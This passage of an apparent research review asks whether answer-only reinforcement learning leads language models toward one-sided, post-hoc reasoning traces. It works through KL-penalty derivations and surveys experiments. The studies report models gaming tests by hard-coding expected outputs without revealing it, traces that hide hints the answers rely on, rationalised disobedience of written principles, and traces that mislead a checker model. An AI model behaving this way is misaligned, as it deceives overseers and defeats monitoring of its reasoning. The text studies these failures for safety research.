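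Answer-only training would then favor a trace that mostly reads like a justification but contains one test that could refute it. The size of this effect depends on whether the model already writes such traces.

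## What a KL penalty does to inherited styles of justification

Premise 5 combines the claim that the reference model readily writes justifications with the claim that the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to that habit. The claim about the penalty follows from algebra, at least for an idealized training run. The claim about the reference model depends on what text it learned from, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

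### The best distribution under a penalty

With a KL penalty, training maximizes:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model, the average is over responses y written by the trained model π, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes departures from π₀. The divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as π shifts toward responses that π₀ rarely writes.

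Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the distribution that maximizes J:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the maximum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β × (log π*(y) − log π₀(y) + log Z). Substituting this into J cancels the terms in π₀ and leaves:

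J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so J is largest when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues compare the formula to Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Under an answer-only reward, two responses with the same answer earn the same reward. The formula multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays as it was:

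π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)

If the reference model reaches "do not tell" through justifying traces three times as often as through weighing traces, so does the optimal model, whatever the value of β.

The chain rule for KL divergence leads to the same result by another route. It splits the divergence between two models into a part for the answers and a part for the traces behind each answer:

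KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(answers) + average over answers of KL(traces that end in that answer)

An answer-only reward depends only on how often the model gives each answer. Changing the mix of traces that lead to each answer doesn't raise the reward but does increase the KL penalty, so the optimal model keeps the mix it inherited.

### Four kinds of response

Suppose the reference model leans towards "do not tell" on the question about the sister, giving that answer 80% of the time. Its responses fall into the four kinds below. Strictly, a justifying trace defends the model's leaning, so the 5% of responses that argue one-sidedly for "tell" share only the style of justification. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by e², or about 7.39, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

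| Response | Reference model | Optimum, "do not tell" rewarded | Optimum, "tell" rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifying, "do not tell" | 0.60 | 0.725 | 0.263 |
| Justifying, "tell" | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Weighing, "do not tell" | 0.20 | 0.242 | 0.088 |
| Weighing, "tell" | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.487 |
| All justifying | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| All rewarded | | 0.97 | 0.65 |

In every column, justifying traces make up 75% of the "do not tell" responses and 25% of the "tell" responses. Only the proportion of each answer changes, and lowering β shifts it further until the model gives only the rewarded answer. The overall share of justifying traces can therefore reach at most 75% if the trainers reward "do not tell", and it falls towards 25% if they reward "tell".

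The same formula multiplies each style's share by 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × s before the shares are rescaled to sum to 1, where s is how often that style earns the reward in the reference model. When "do not tell" earns the reward, s is 0.92 for justifying traces and 0.57 for weighing traces, so the share of justifying traces grows. When "tell" earns the reward, s is 0.08 and 0.43, so their share shrinks. If both styles earned the reward equally often, neither share would change at any β. Which style gains therefore depends on the reward gap in premise 4. The KL penalty helps preserve an inherited style but does not itself increase that style's share.

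Without a KL penalty, a common style of justification can take over. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that a right-or-wrong reward gives the same score to a model that always writes one correct response and a model that writes every correct response in its natural proportion. Which one results therefore depends on the path training takes. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified model that picks a reasoning strategy and then an answer. Without a penalty, the model collapses onto whichever successful strategies were most likely at the start.

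The four kinds of response show how large this effect can be. Each kind has its own adjustable score, and plain gradient ascent with no penalty runs until 99% of responses earn the reward. If the rewarded answer is "do not tell", justification rises from 65% to 94%, well past the ceiling of 75%. If the rewarded answer is "tell", justification falls to 1.5%, because weighing was the more common way to reach that answer. A strong penalty would have limited both changes.

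### How strong the penalty is in practice

The example used β = 0.5 to keep the arithmetic visible, but published recipes use far smaller values. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.001 for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 for language models on grade-school mathematics, and 0.04 for a GRPO baseline trained from scratch. That baseline has no reference model, so the penalty keeps it close to the recent snapshot of itself that produced the samples. Without the penalty, its errors rose during training.

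Other researchers leave the KL penalty out. Dymetman cites two 2025 papers that advocate dropping it as needlessly conservative for long traces. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) cites four recent works that favor dropping it, but argues that their case applies mainly to models that haven't been fine-tuned, and keeps the penalty for stability. So research recipes in 2025 and 2026 commonly used either a small KL coefficient or none. These recipes are weak evidence of how the largest commercial models are trained.

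A small coefficient only weakly preserves the mix. If training lets justifying traces drift from 75% to 95% of the "do not tell" responses, the KL divergence rises by 0.144. At β = 0.5, the added penalty is 0.072, a noticeable amount. At β = 0.001, it is 0.00014, equal to the reward for between one and two right answers in 10,000. Random variation in sampling could easily have a larger effect.

Any reward difference between styles also overwhelms a small enough KL penalty. Under the earlier length penalty, a right answer earned 0.99 after a short justifying trace and 0.97 after a longer weighing trace. At the optimum, this difference multiplies the odds of justification among right answers by exp(0.02/β). The factor is 1.04 when β is 0.5 and 1.65 when β is 0.04. At β = 0.001 it is about 485 million, and weighing traces almost vanish. The inherited mix of styles is preserved exactly only when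 the two rewards are equal, and the smaller β is, the smaller the difference needed to shift the mix.

GRPO weakens the KL penalty further because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards before applying the penalty. When 80% of responses are right, the standard deviation is 0.4, so a KL coefficient of 0.04 has roughly the effect that 0.016 would have with the raw reward.

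*Scaling Up RL* describes a complication that works in the same direction. As training went on, the penalty came to dominate the updates and progress slowed, so the researchers periodically reset the reference model to the current one. If each stage reached its optimum, two stages at β would equal one stage at β/2. Exact optimization would therefore preserve the mix of reasoning traces behind each answer, but any drift before a reset would become part of the new reference model, and the penalty would then discourage reversing it.

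### Training that stops short

The formula describes the optimum, which real runs don't reach. With β = 0.04, it multiplies the odds of a right answer by e²⁵, about 72 billion, so a model that starts out right once in a hundred tries would end up right essentially always. In Dymetman's version of the formula, a model that starts at 10% accuracy reaches 90% at the optimum with β = 0.23, and one that starts at 50% does so with β = 0.45. Coefficients a tenth or a hundredth of that size imply near-perfect accuracy, which trained models often lack, so those models must have stopped far from the optimum.

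So what happens during training matters more, and training favors common traces. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that, among correct responses, those the starting model writes more often are more likely to gain probability. If the update could use every correct response at once, each would gain in proportion to its initial probability and their relative shares would stay the same, but training uses only the responses it samples. Among groups of eight traces drawn from the reference model in the table, 73% include a weighing trace that ends in "tell", and only 34% include a justifying trace that does.

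In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of variety to the training objective. They define the target directly as the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out and the proportions of its right ones unchanged, then train with other measures of distance that penalize missing part of that target. In theory, KL-penalized training approaches the same distribution as β shrinks. On a theorem-proving benchmark, their method kept a wider range of successful proofs than earlier methods did.

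### Shared parameters

The four kinds of response had independent scores. A language model can't adjust the probability of each response independently, because the same parameters produce all of them, so it may be unable to represent the optimal mix.

Dymetman gives a small example. The responses are strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a string is right if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 strings are right. The trained model sees only the previous symbol when choosing the next, so it can't use the first symbol when choosing the third. It can't reproduce the reference model's mix of right strings, but it can learn to repeat the same symbol. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. The other six right strings had made up about half of the reference model's right answers. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

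This happened with a penalty in place, and lowering the penalty made it worse. Language models are far more flexible than this toy model, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over. The mechanism could carry over if it is easier for a model to repeat a stock argument for "do not tell" than to vary its argument with the facts and still reach the same answer.

Prompts also share parameters, so training on one can change the model's behavior on another. Trainers measure the KL penalty on the training prompts, so it doesn't directly limit how much the model changes on other prompts. In a simplified model, Cheng and colleagues show that training multiplies the odds of a strategy on a new prompt by one term for each training prompt. Each term is the factor by which the strategy's odds changed on that training prompt, raised to the power of the overlap between the two prompts' internal features.

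Suppose that training on ten mathematics questions multiplies the odds of weighing by four on each, and that each has an overlap of 0.1 with the question about the sister. The odds of weighing on that question then also rise fourfold, which takes weighing from 35% to 68% of traces, even though the model was never rewarded on that question. If training on the ten questions had favored justification, justification would have spread by the same rule. Cheng and colleagues assume that the training prompts have no features in common. Real questions certainly do, so the rule is better for predicting the direction of the effect than its size.

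Their measurements roughly fit this. After 200 steps of GRPO on mathematics, their Qwen and Gemma models both improved on mathematics but moved in opposite directions on many other tasks, despite training on the same data.

### Changing only the answer

GRPO usually applies the KL penalty to each token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the penalty at a token as β times the difference between the log-probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that this favors a shortcut in which training mostly changes the final answer, because rewriting the whole trace would be penalized at many more tokens. The argument concerns a reward for agreeing with the majority of sampled answers, which ignores the trace as other answer-only rewards do.

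The conclusion holds when the trace leaves the answer open, but overriding a trace that has already reached an answer incurs a large penalty. If a weighing trace ends with "so the doctor should tell her" and the reference model would follow it with "do not tell" once in a thousand times, forcing that answer adds log 1000, or 6.9, to the divergence. Restricting the reference model in the table to its "do not tell" responses, which make up 80% of the total, adds log(1/0.8), or 0.22. The optimal model therefore gets the rewarded answer mostly by favoring traces that lead to it, and seldom by contradicting a trace that doesn't.

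### Which habits the reference model brings

The usual suggestion is that any habits the penalty preserves come from human writing, because people often reach a verdict before they find reasons for it.

Ziva Kunda's 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, concluded that people who want a particular answer search memory selectively for beliefs and rules that support it. They can't believe just anything, because they need a case that would persuade a neutral observer. Jonathan Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) made a stronger claim about moral judgment, that a quick intuition produces the verdict and reasoning usually comes afterwards to defend it. His best-known example is a story of secret, consensual incest that harms no one. Many people called it wrong, gave reasons that the story had already ruled out, and kept the verdict when those reasons failed.

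Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved for argument, which would explain why people collect evidence for their own side. They also stressed that people judge other people's arguments much better than their own. About one person in ten solves the abstract version of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, when working alone, and groups who can discuss it do far better. In Haidt's model, too, other people's reasons can change a person's mind.

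These theories describe how people reach verdicts, but a language model learns from what people write, so the theories don't establish what a model inherits. Someone who decides on instinct may still write a balanced essay with the objections in order, and a judge who wavered for weeks may publish an opinion that reads as though the outcome was never in doubt. Forum arguments also contain objections that the first posters left out. The theories don't measure what share of moral writing runs from verdict to reasons, so that share would have to be counted.

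Even a count of the text would not be enough, because an even-handed tone doesn't show that the verdict could have changed.

### Moral language that doesn't match the human pattern

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared models' moral reasoning with people's, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. Stages 1 and 2 appeal to punishment and self-interest, stages 3 and 4 to social expectations and rules, and stages 5 and 6 to abstract principles such as human dignity. Thirteen models answered six classic dilemmas, including whether a doctor should tell the truth, under three kinds of prompt. Language models assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses.

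| Kohlberg stage | Share of models' responses | Typical human share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1% | about 15% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of responses, and every model averaged at least 5. If models simply reproduced average human moral reasoning, stage 4 should dominate. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or a moral philosopher's answer did not significantly change the stage. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and suspect that alignment training, the fine-tuning that rewards answers people approve of, taught the models to sound principled.

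The mismatch is good evidence against the idea that a model inherits ordinary human reasoning unchanged. The explanation is less certain, because the human shares describe people in general, and people who write about ethics probably appeal to principles more often. Kasat and colleagues offer Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, as a partial control, since it had less moral training and should score lower. But in their results it averaged 5.33, above the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of similar size. They acknowledge that the judges also had alignment training and may respond to the same rhetoric.

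The study also found that some models gave high-stage reasons for actions that looked lower-stage. We can't tell from this apparent mismatch how many traces were justifying a choice, because Kohlberg classified the reasons a person gave and not the choice itself. In his scheme, a person can give principled reasons either for telling the sister or for keeping quiet. The result does suggest that the style a penalty would preserve may come more from fine-tuning than from people's general habits.

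### The reference model has usually had lessons

Reinforcement learning for reasoning often starts from a model already fine-tuned on example responses, and that model then serves as the reference for the KL penalty. Developers choose those examples. Qwen3's developers, for example, filtered out guesswork.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human chess games. They then sampled several possible continuations from each puzzle position and fine-tuned the models to write these out as a branching tree before committing to the best line. A KL penalty towards such a model would help to keep the habit of listing alternatives. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) cites work showing that models which already verify steps and backtrack gain more from the same reinforcement learning, and that extra pretraining on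 text rich in these behaviors improves models that lack them.

Fine-tuning can also narrow the range of styles before reinforcement learning begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares a base model, models that went through the full post-training sequence, and a separate group called RL-Zero. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a fully post-trained reasoning model with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's right answers were twice as varied, and taking a majority vote over its samples raised accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the other model. In that comparison at least, reinforcement learning did not remove most of the variety.

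This means that the "inherited" habits in premise 5 are partly a design decision. The KL penalty preserves justification if a laboratory fine-tunes on moral examples that follow a single confident line of argument, and it preserves weighing of the considerations if the examples reverse themselves when the facts warrant it.

### Habits too rare to reinforce

A style that the reference model hardly ever uses is hard to reinforce because training rarely samples it. If the reference model writes a response once in a million times and only that response earns the reward, the formula makes it nearly certain at the optimum when β is 0.04. But training has to sample the response before it can reinforce it, and in groups of eight it would appear about once in 125,000 groups. Researchers call the probability that a starting model gives to good responses its coverage.

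In Clay and colleagues' film-quotation task, a model that initially produced the quotation 3.52% of the time ended at 99.9%, while one that started at 0.48% ended at 10.0%. At those starting rates, the quotation would appear in about one in four groups of eight samples for the first model and one in 26 for the second.

These numbers don't mark a general threshold. The researchers ran the same test on one competition mathematics problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 3.92% of the time before training. Training raised that to only 10.2%, although the model started at a higher rate than the one that mastered the quotation. The starting rate comes from five successes in 128 attempts, so the true figure could plausibly have been between 1% and 9%. Partial credit for correct intermediate steps, which is no longer an answer-only reward, raised the same model to 92.2%.

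A model that weighs considerations on a third of its moral questions, like the one in the table, produces plenty of examples of weighing for training. But traces that consider an objection and then abandon the initial leaning may be scarce. If the reference model writes one such trace in every 500 responses, 98% of groups of eight will contain none, and the model will have almost no chance to learn when reversing earns more reward.

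### Building strategies from common parts

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against some researchers' conclusion that reinforcement learning only reweights what a model could already do. The researchers controlled everything the model had seen. They trained a small model from scratch on a letter puzzle in which rules replace one letter with a short string, such as b with "dff", and it learned to apply single rules forwards and backwards. They then gave it long strings to reduce to a single letter, with a reward of 1 if the steps were in the right format and the last letter was correct. The KL coefficient was 0.001.

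The harder puzzles could not be solved one rule at a time within the 256-token limit. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. During training, it first became more reliable at single rules, then began to combine several valid rules into one step. These combined steps overtook single-rule steps after about 12,500 iterations.

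So the complete solutions were missing, or far too rare to find, but their component steps were common. Easier puzzles made up 60% of the training set and could be solved one rule at a time, so the model earned rewards early. The order of the steps in pretraining also mattered. A model pretrained on about the same number of reductions, but seldom on several in a row, largely failed to develop the combined steps.

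The researchers repeated the main test by having Qwen3-4B simplify logical circuits. Fine-tuning taught it to remove one gate at a time, and GRPO then rewarded only the final answer. On four levels where removing gates singly would exceed the limit, the GRPO-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts, while the starting model had rarely solved any of them in 1,024. GRPO also led the model to apply a related simplification that training had never required, correctly in 7 of 9 cases, but it never found a structurally different one in 11 opportunities.

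Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained models by imitating only successful responses. Those models picked up many invalid steps that happened to appear in those responses. GRPO suppressed such steps because it pushes each feature of a trace up or down according to the difference between how often the feature appears in right responses and in wrong ones. The same difference raised or lowered the share of justifying traces in the group of eight, and imitating successes alone doesn't use it.

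Evidence from less controlled settings is mixed. Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on easy chess puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but also reinforced some wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions from the model before and after training, and sorted them by basic approach. Training reduced the average number of approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 original responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 after training used a faster search. An approach missing from 16 samples could still have had a probability of several percent,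 so much of that 12.7% may come from reweighting approaches the starting model already had.

Qu proposes that the answer depends on how often the starting model produces complete solutions and how well it performs the separate parts. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions performed every part reliably but still failed to improve because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest amount of fine-tuning on complete solutions was enough for reinforcement learning to start improving them.

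On the question about the sister, a large model can almost certainly state the patient's objection, estimate how many families would avoid testing if doctors broke confidences, and say which fact would settle the matter. Even if those steps rarely change the answer it leans toward, answer-only training could still teach it to combine them into real weighing, provided that other questions reward a change of mind often enough for the model to practice it. The letter puzzles were designed to provide such practice, with easy cases that earned reward early in training.

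## Experiments that measure reasoning before and after answer-only training

If the selection argument is right, training a model on answers alone should make justifying traces more common on questions where its first answer is usually right, and weighing traces more common where it is often wrong. Several groups have compared traces before and after such training. Most measured whether the answer depends on the trace, which is only part of the question, and their results conflict.

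### A trained preference against written principles

Howe and Carroll's experiment comes closest to measuring one-sided reasoning. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. The first rewarded compliance with harmful requests. The other four used everyday choices between a safe option and a gamble, or between a smaller payoff now and a larger one later, and each setting always rewarded the same side. As a result, one model learned to recommend the safe option whatever the odds, and another learned to recommend the gamble.

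Each setting had fewer than 240 training prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, each with a trace and an answer. A program scored the choices 0 or 1, and a second copy of Llama graded compliance with harmful requests from 1 to 10. Badly formatted responses lost points. The researchers trained the model on the best and worst of the 16, labeled "chosen" and "rejected", and repeated this for ten rounds with fresh responses.

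The training method was KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which needs only a good-or-bad label for each response. Let m = log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is how much training has raised the log-probability of response y relative to the reference model. Let z be the average of m over the model's own responses, which is its KL divergence from the reference model. Leaving out scale factors, KTO increases σ(m − z) for a good response and σ(z − m) for a bad one, where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Training therefore has less effect on a response when its m is far above or below z. As in GRPO, the trace gets the same credit as the answer.

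Unlike GRPO, KTO kept updating the model even on questions it always got right. Howe and Carroll broke ties arbitrarily, so when all 16 responses to a choice question were right, KTO still trained on one labeled "good" and one labeled "bad", although their rewards were equal. Such labels should roughly cancel out over many prompts, but they add noise to the last rounds.

The researchers then gave the trained models about 60 new prompts per setting, along with written principles that opposed the trained behavior. Over the ten rounds, all five models followed the principles less, and their traces contained reasons for disobeying. One model took an immediate payoff although the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, and it played down the loss by writing "I may not even need it in a year".

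Howe and Carroll measured motivated reasoning by having Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read the principles, the prompt and the trace, then score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The average score rose steadily with training in all five settings. One author also scored 50 traces from round eight of a single setting. The author's and Gemini's scores matched exactly on 27 traces and were within one point on 46. When scores were grouped into 1–2 and 3–5, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

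That agreement is good, but it comes from one rater who knew the hypothesis. The judge also saw the principles, and a trace usually shows which option the model will choose, so disobedience alone may have raised the score. The share of fully genuine traces did fall as obedience fell. The stronger evidence is that the model trained towards caution and the model trained towards risk each gave reasons for doing the opposite of what its principles prescribed, so the reasons followed the reward and not the merits of the options.

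The traces also misled an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B that checked the answers against the principles. When it read the traces, it approved a growing number of answers that it had correctly flagged without them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in the same role, was misled on at most two of about 60.

Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one model. Their main prompt asked the model to say which response it believed correct before working through the principles, which encourages post-hoc reasoning. They answer that the model writes everything in one pass and has already read the principles when it states its view. They tried a stricter prompt that simply told the model to follow the principles. With this prompt, obedience was higher on average, but in most settings it still declined with training and motivated reasoning still increased, though less smoothly.

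The experiment is also a limited test of premise 4. During training, the reward always favored the same side and nothing opposed the rewarded answer, so the model soon earned the reward nearly every time by following its leaning. Weighing could then lose reward, and there were almost no errors left for it to correct. The experiment therefore shows what a model with a strong trained leaning writes when its instructions forbid it to act on that leaning. It doesn't show that justifying traces replaced weighing traces during training, because the researchers looked for motivated reasoning only on the test prompts. The judge also scored only how a trace reads, not whether it could have changed the answer.

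### Two measures of whether the trace does any work

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* compares two measures of reasoning before and after training Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can check.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the probability of a model's final answer changes when its trace is cut short. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer when it has to answer after k tokens of the trace, and p_T the probability after the whole trace. CIR is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between p_k and p_T, averaged over all cutting points. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical, so a model that would have given the same answer at any point scores near zero.

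The question about the sister shows what CIR detects. Suppose the model's final probability of answering "tell" is 0.99 in each case below. The probabilities are invented, and the divergences use natural logarithms.

| Trace | Probability of "tell" when cut short | CIR |
|---|---|---|
| Defends "tell" from the start | 0.90 throughout | 0.02 |
| Takes the objection seriously, then returns to "tell" | 0.90 for the first third, 0.50 for the second, 0.99 for the last | 0.07 |
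| Starts from "do not tell" and reverses | 0.20 for the first half, 0.99 for the second | 0.20 |

CIR clearly distinguishes the reversal from the defense. It hardly distinguishes the defense from a trace in which the model seriously reconsidered its verdict and then returned to it, since both score below 0.1, the level under which the researchers treat a trace as close to unused. A low CIR therefore doesn't rule out some deliberation, and a high one may come from plain calculation, as in a long sum.

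Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether an outsider could reach the answer from the trace. A program deletes the answer wherever the trace states it. A second model, GPT-4o mini, then answers twice, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. SR is 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they differ. The one-sided trace about the sister would very probably score 1, since all its reasons point the same way. A trace that left the two sides close might score 0, so SR can give balanced reasoning a lower score.

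Training lowered CIR on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, and SR fell on most tasks with smaller gains. Tasks with high CIR before training tended to have high CIR afterward (a rank correlation of 0.40), and the tendency was stronger for SR (0.62). On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations and used them. On a task that required a series of operations on a number grid, accuracy improved, but the traces shrank to vague plans that left out the intermediate grids.

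Models trained to answer without a trace roughly matched the ordinary models on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the models without traces fell 18 points behind, so the reward apparently reinforced the reasoning as well as the answer on those tasks.

A little supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning changed the outcome. The researchers took eight tasks whose CIR and SR had ended near zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write worked reasoning for them, as if teaching a student. They then fine-tuned the model on those traces without the answers.

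| Example traces before reinforcement learning | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy stalled at about 0.3 without example traces and reached 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets of examples. So the same reward preserved and strengthened a useful way of reasoning when the model already had one, but the trace deteriorated when it did not. This agrees with the first half of premise 5, that starting habits matter.

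The study provides little evidence about the kind of justification that matters for moral questions. The researchers preferred tasks with many possible answers to tasks with two, and a model is least likely to have a firm first answer when there are many. A degraded trace on a grid puzzle may be filler that doesn't argue for any answer.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

Other experiments plant an answer in the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it. In 2025 Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and picked out the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. It then measured how often the trace mentioned the hint during a run of reinforcement learning that scored only outcomes. This rate rose early in training, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another, so most uses of a hint still went unreported. The early rise shows that training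 on outcomes does not always make traces less faithful from the start.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) included the hints in training. They used GRPO to train Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic problems that came with a guess attributed to a Stanford professor, which was right 75% of the time. The hint acts like a leaning with a known q of 0.75. Repeating it gets an average reward of 0.75, so calculating gets a higher average reward only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. Under ordinary GRPO, accuracy settled near 75%, and the model followed wrong hints increasingly often.

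The model's traces seldom contained the hinted number, even though its answers repeated it. A trace can hardly justify a number it never mentions, so these traces don't fit the definition of justifying traces. They resemble the vestigial text of the loan experiment. The researchers also altered the hint in the prompt and, separately, in the trace, and found that the answer came to depend more on the prompt as training went on.

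Jia and colleagues found a similar pattern in code repair, where the reward counted only the tests that the model could see. Gemma 3 4B learned to pass nearly all of them, often by hard-coding the expected outputs, while its success on hidden tests stayed around 32%. The model almost never revealed the hard-coding in its traces. A third experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints and inserted wrong hints only during testing. Among the responses that followed a hint, the share that mentioned it declined with training. The reward did not involve hints, so the decline must have come from a broader change in how the model used its traces.

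The researchers largely prevented this without changing the reward. In the version that worked best, only the trace positions contribute directly to the parameter update, not those of the prompt or answer. With this change, about 90% of the responses that followed a hint in the mathematics experiment contained some sign of the hint, and accuracy without hints was unaffected. Premise 2 therefore depends on the usual update rule, which developers could change while still scoring only the answer.

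### Traces that part from the answer

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, planted arguments instead of hints. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, law and the review of scientific papers. For each problem, o3 wrote plausible but flawed reasoning towards a wrong answer, and the researchers inserted it at the start of the tested model's trace. They called a model faithful on a problem if it met two conditions. First, the trace and answer had to agree, both with and without the planted reasoning, unless the model explained why it had changed its conclusion. Second, the planted reasoning had to change the conclusion of either the trace or the answer. The researchers counted only cases where the planted argument opposed the model's original conclusion.

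They applied the test to publicly released versions of two model families at different stages of training.

| Stage of training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning | 58.7% | no such version |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning was associated with a drop of 10 to 14 points, but MiMo showed almost no drop when reinforcement learning started from the pretrained model. The second condition makes these results harder to interpret. A model that spots the planted error, says so and returns to its original answer fails because it has changed neither conclusion, even though a person weighing a bad argument would do the same. In most failures, though, the model moved from the planted argument to a different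 conclusion without saying why. This happened most in mathematics and code and much less in law.

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tracked whether a vision-language model's reasoning trace agreed with its answer. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 47,000 questions about counting and spatial relations. The reward was 1 for a right answer in the right format and 0.1 for the right format alone. Accuracy rose, but the share of traces whose conclusion matched the answer generally declined, even on questions with no misleading text. Results varied between random seeds, sometimes by more than they did when the training data changed.

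This decline is poor evidence for the selection argument. A trace that concludes "left" before the model answers "right" doesn't justify the answer, whereas a model skilled at post-hoc justification would produce traces that always match its answers. Zhao and colleagues also tried rewarding only correct answers that matched the trace, which restored agreement. But when they combined this reward with training examples that contained both helpful and misleading captions, the model tended to exploit the helpful ones and did not learn to tell the two apart.

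*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured whether each reasoning step rests on evidence. The questions require facts from several documents, and a verifier checks that each step draws only on the documents needed for the answer. Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy across three benchmarks from 67.8% to 82.8%, but the share of supported steps started at about half and did not meaningfully improve.

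Gui and colleagues' own method raised that share from 51.4% to 82.5%. It makes only the supported steps more likely in a rewarded response and only the unsupported steps less likely in a failed one, so a sound step isn't penalized for a mistake elsewhere. It also changes the reward to discourage guessing when the documents are insufficient. The method needs a list of the documents that settle each question, and there is no list like that for the question about the sister. Even with such a list, one-sided reasoning would pass the check if its facts were in the documents.

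### Models that seem to depend on their traces

One study reports the opposite of this decline. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) asked 16 large models to reason step by step, then deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and asked for the answer again. Necessity is the share of deletions that changed the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that, given alone with the question, were enough to recover the answer. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models depend on their reasoning steps, because models trained this way scored far above related models from the same company.

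| Model | Necessity, film-review sentiment | Sufficiency, film-review sentiment | Necessity, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11% | 97% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B (distilled) | 40% | 44% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98% | 9% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 1.6% | 88% |
| Grok-4, non-reasoning | 7% | 90% | 7% |
| Grok-4, reasoning | 1.4% | 97% | 16% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6% | 68% | 89% |

The figures for OpenAI's o4-mini are hard to believe. On the sentiment test, it recovered the answer from a single sentence only 1.6% of the time, although the film review was still in the prompt and random guessing between the two possible answers would have succeeded half the time. It is likely that many of its replies contained no answer the scoring program could read, and that the program counted each of these as a change. A similar reading error occurred elsewhere in the study. The program initially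 put Claude's necessity at 73% on a news-sorting task, which Basu and Chakraborty corrected to 3.5%.

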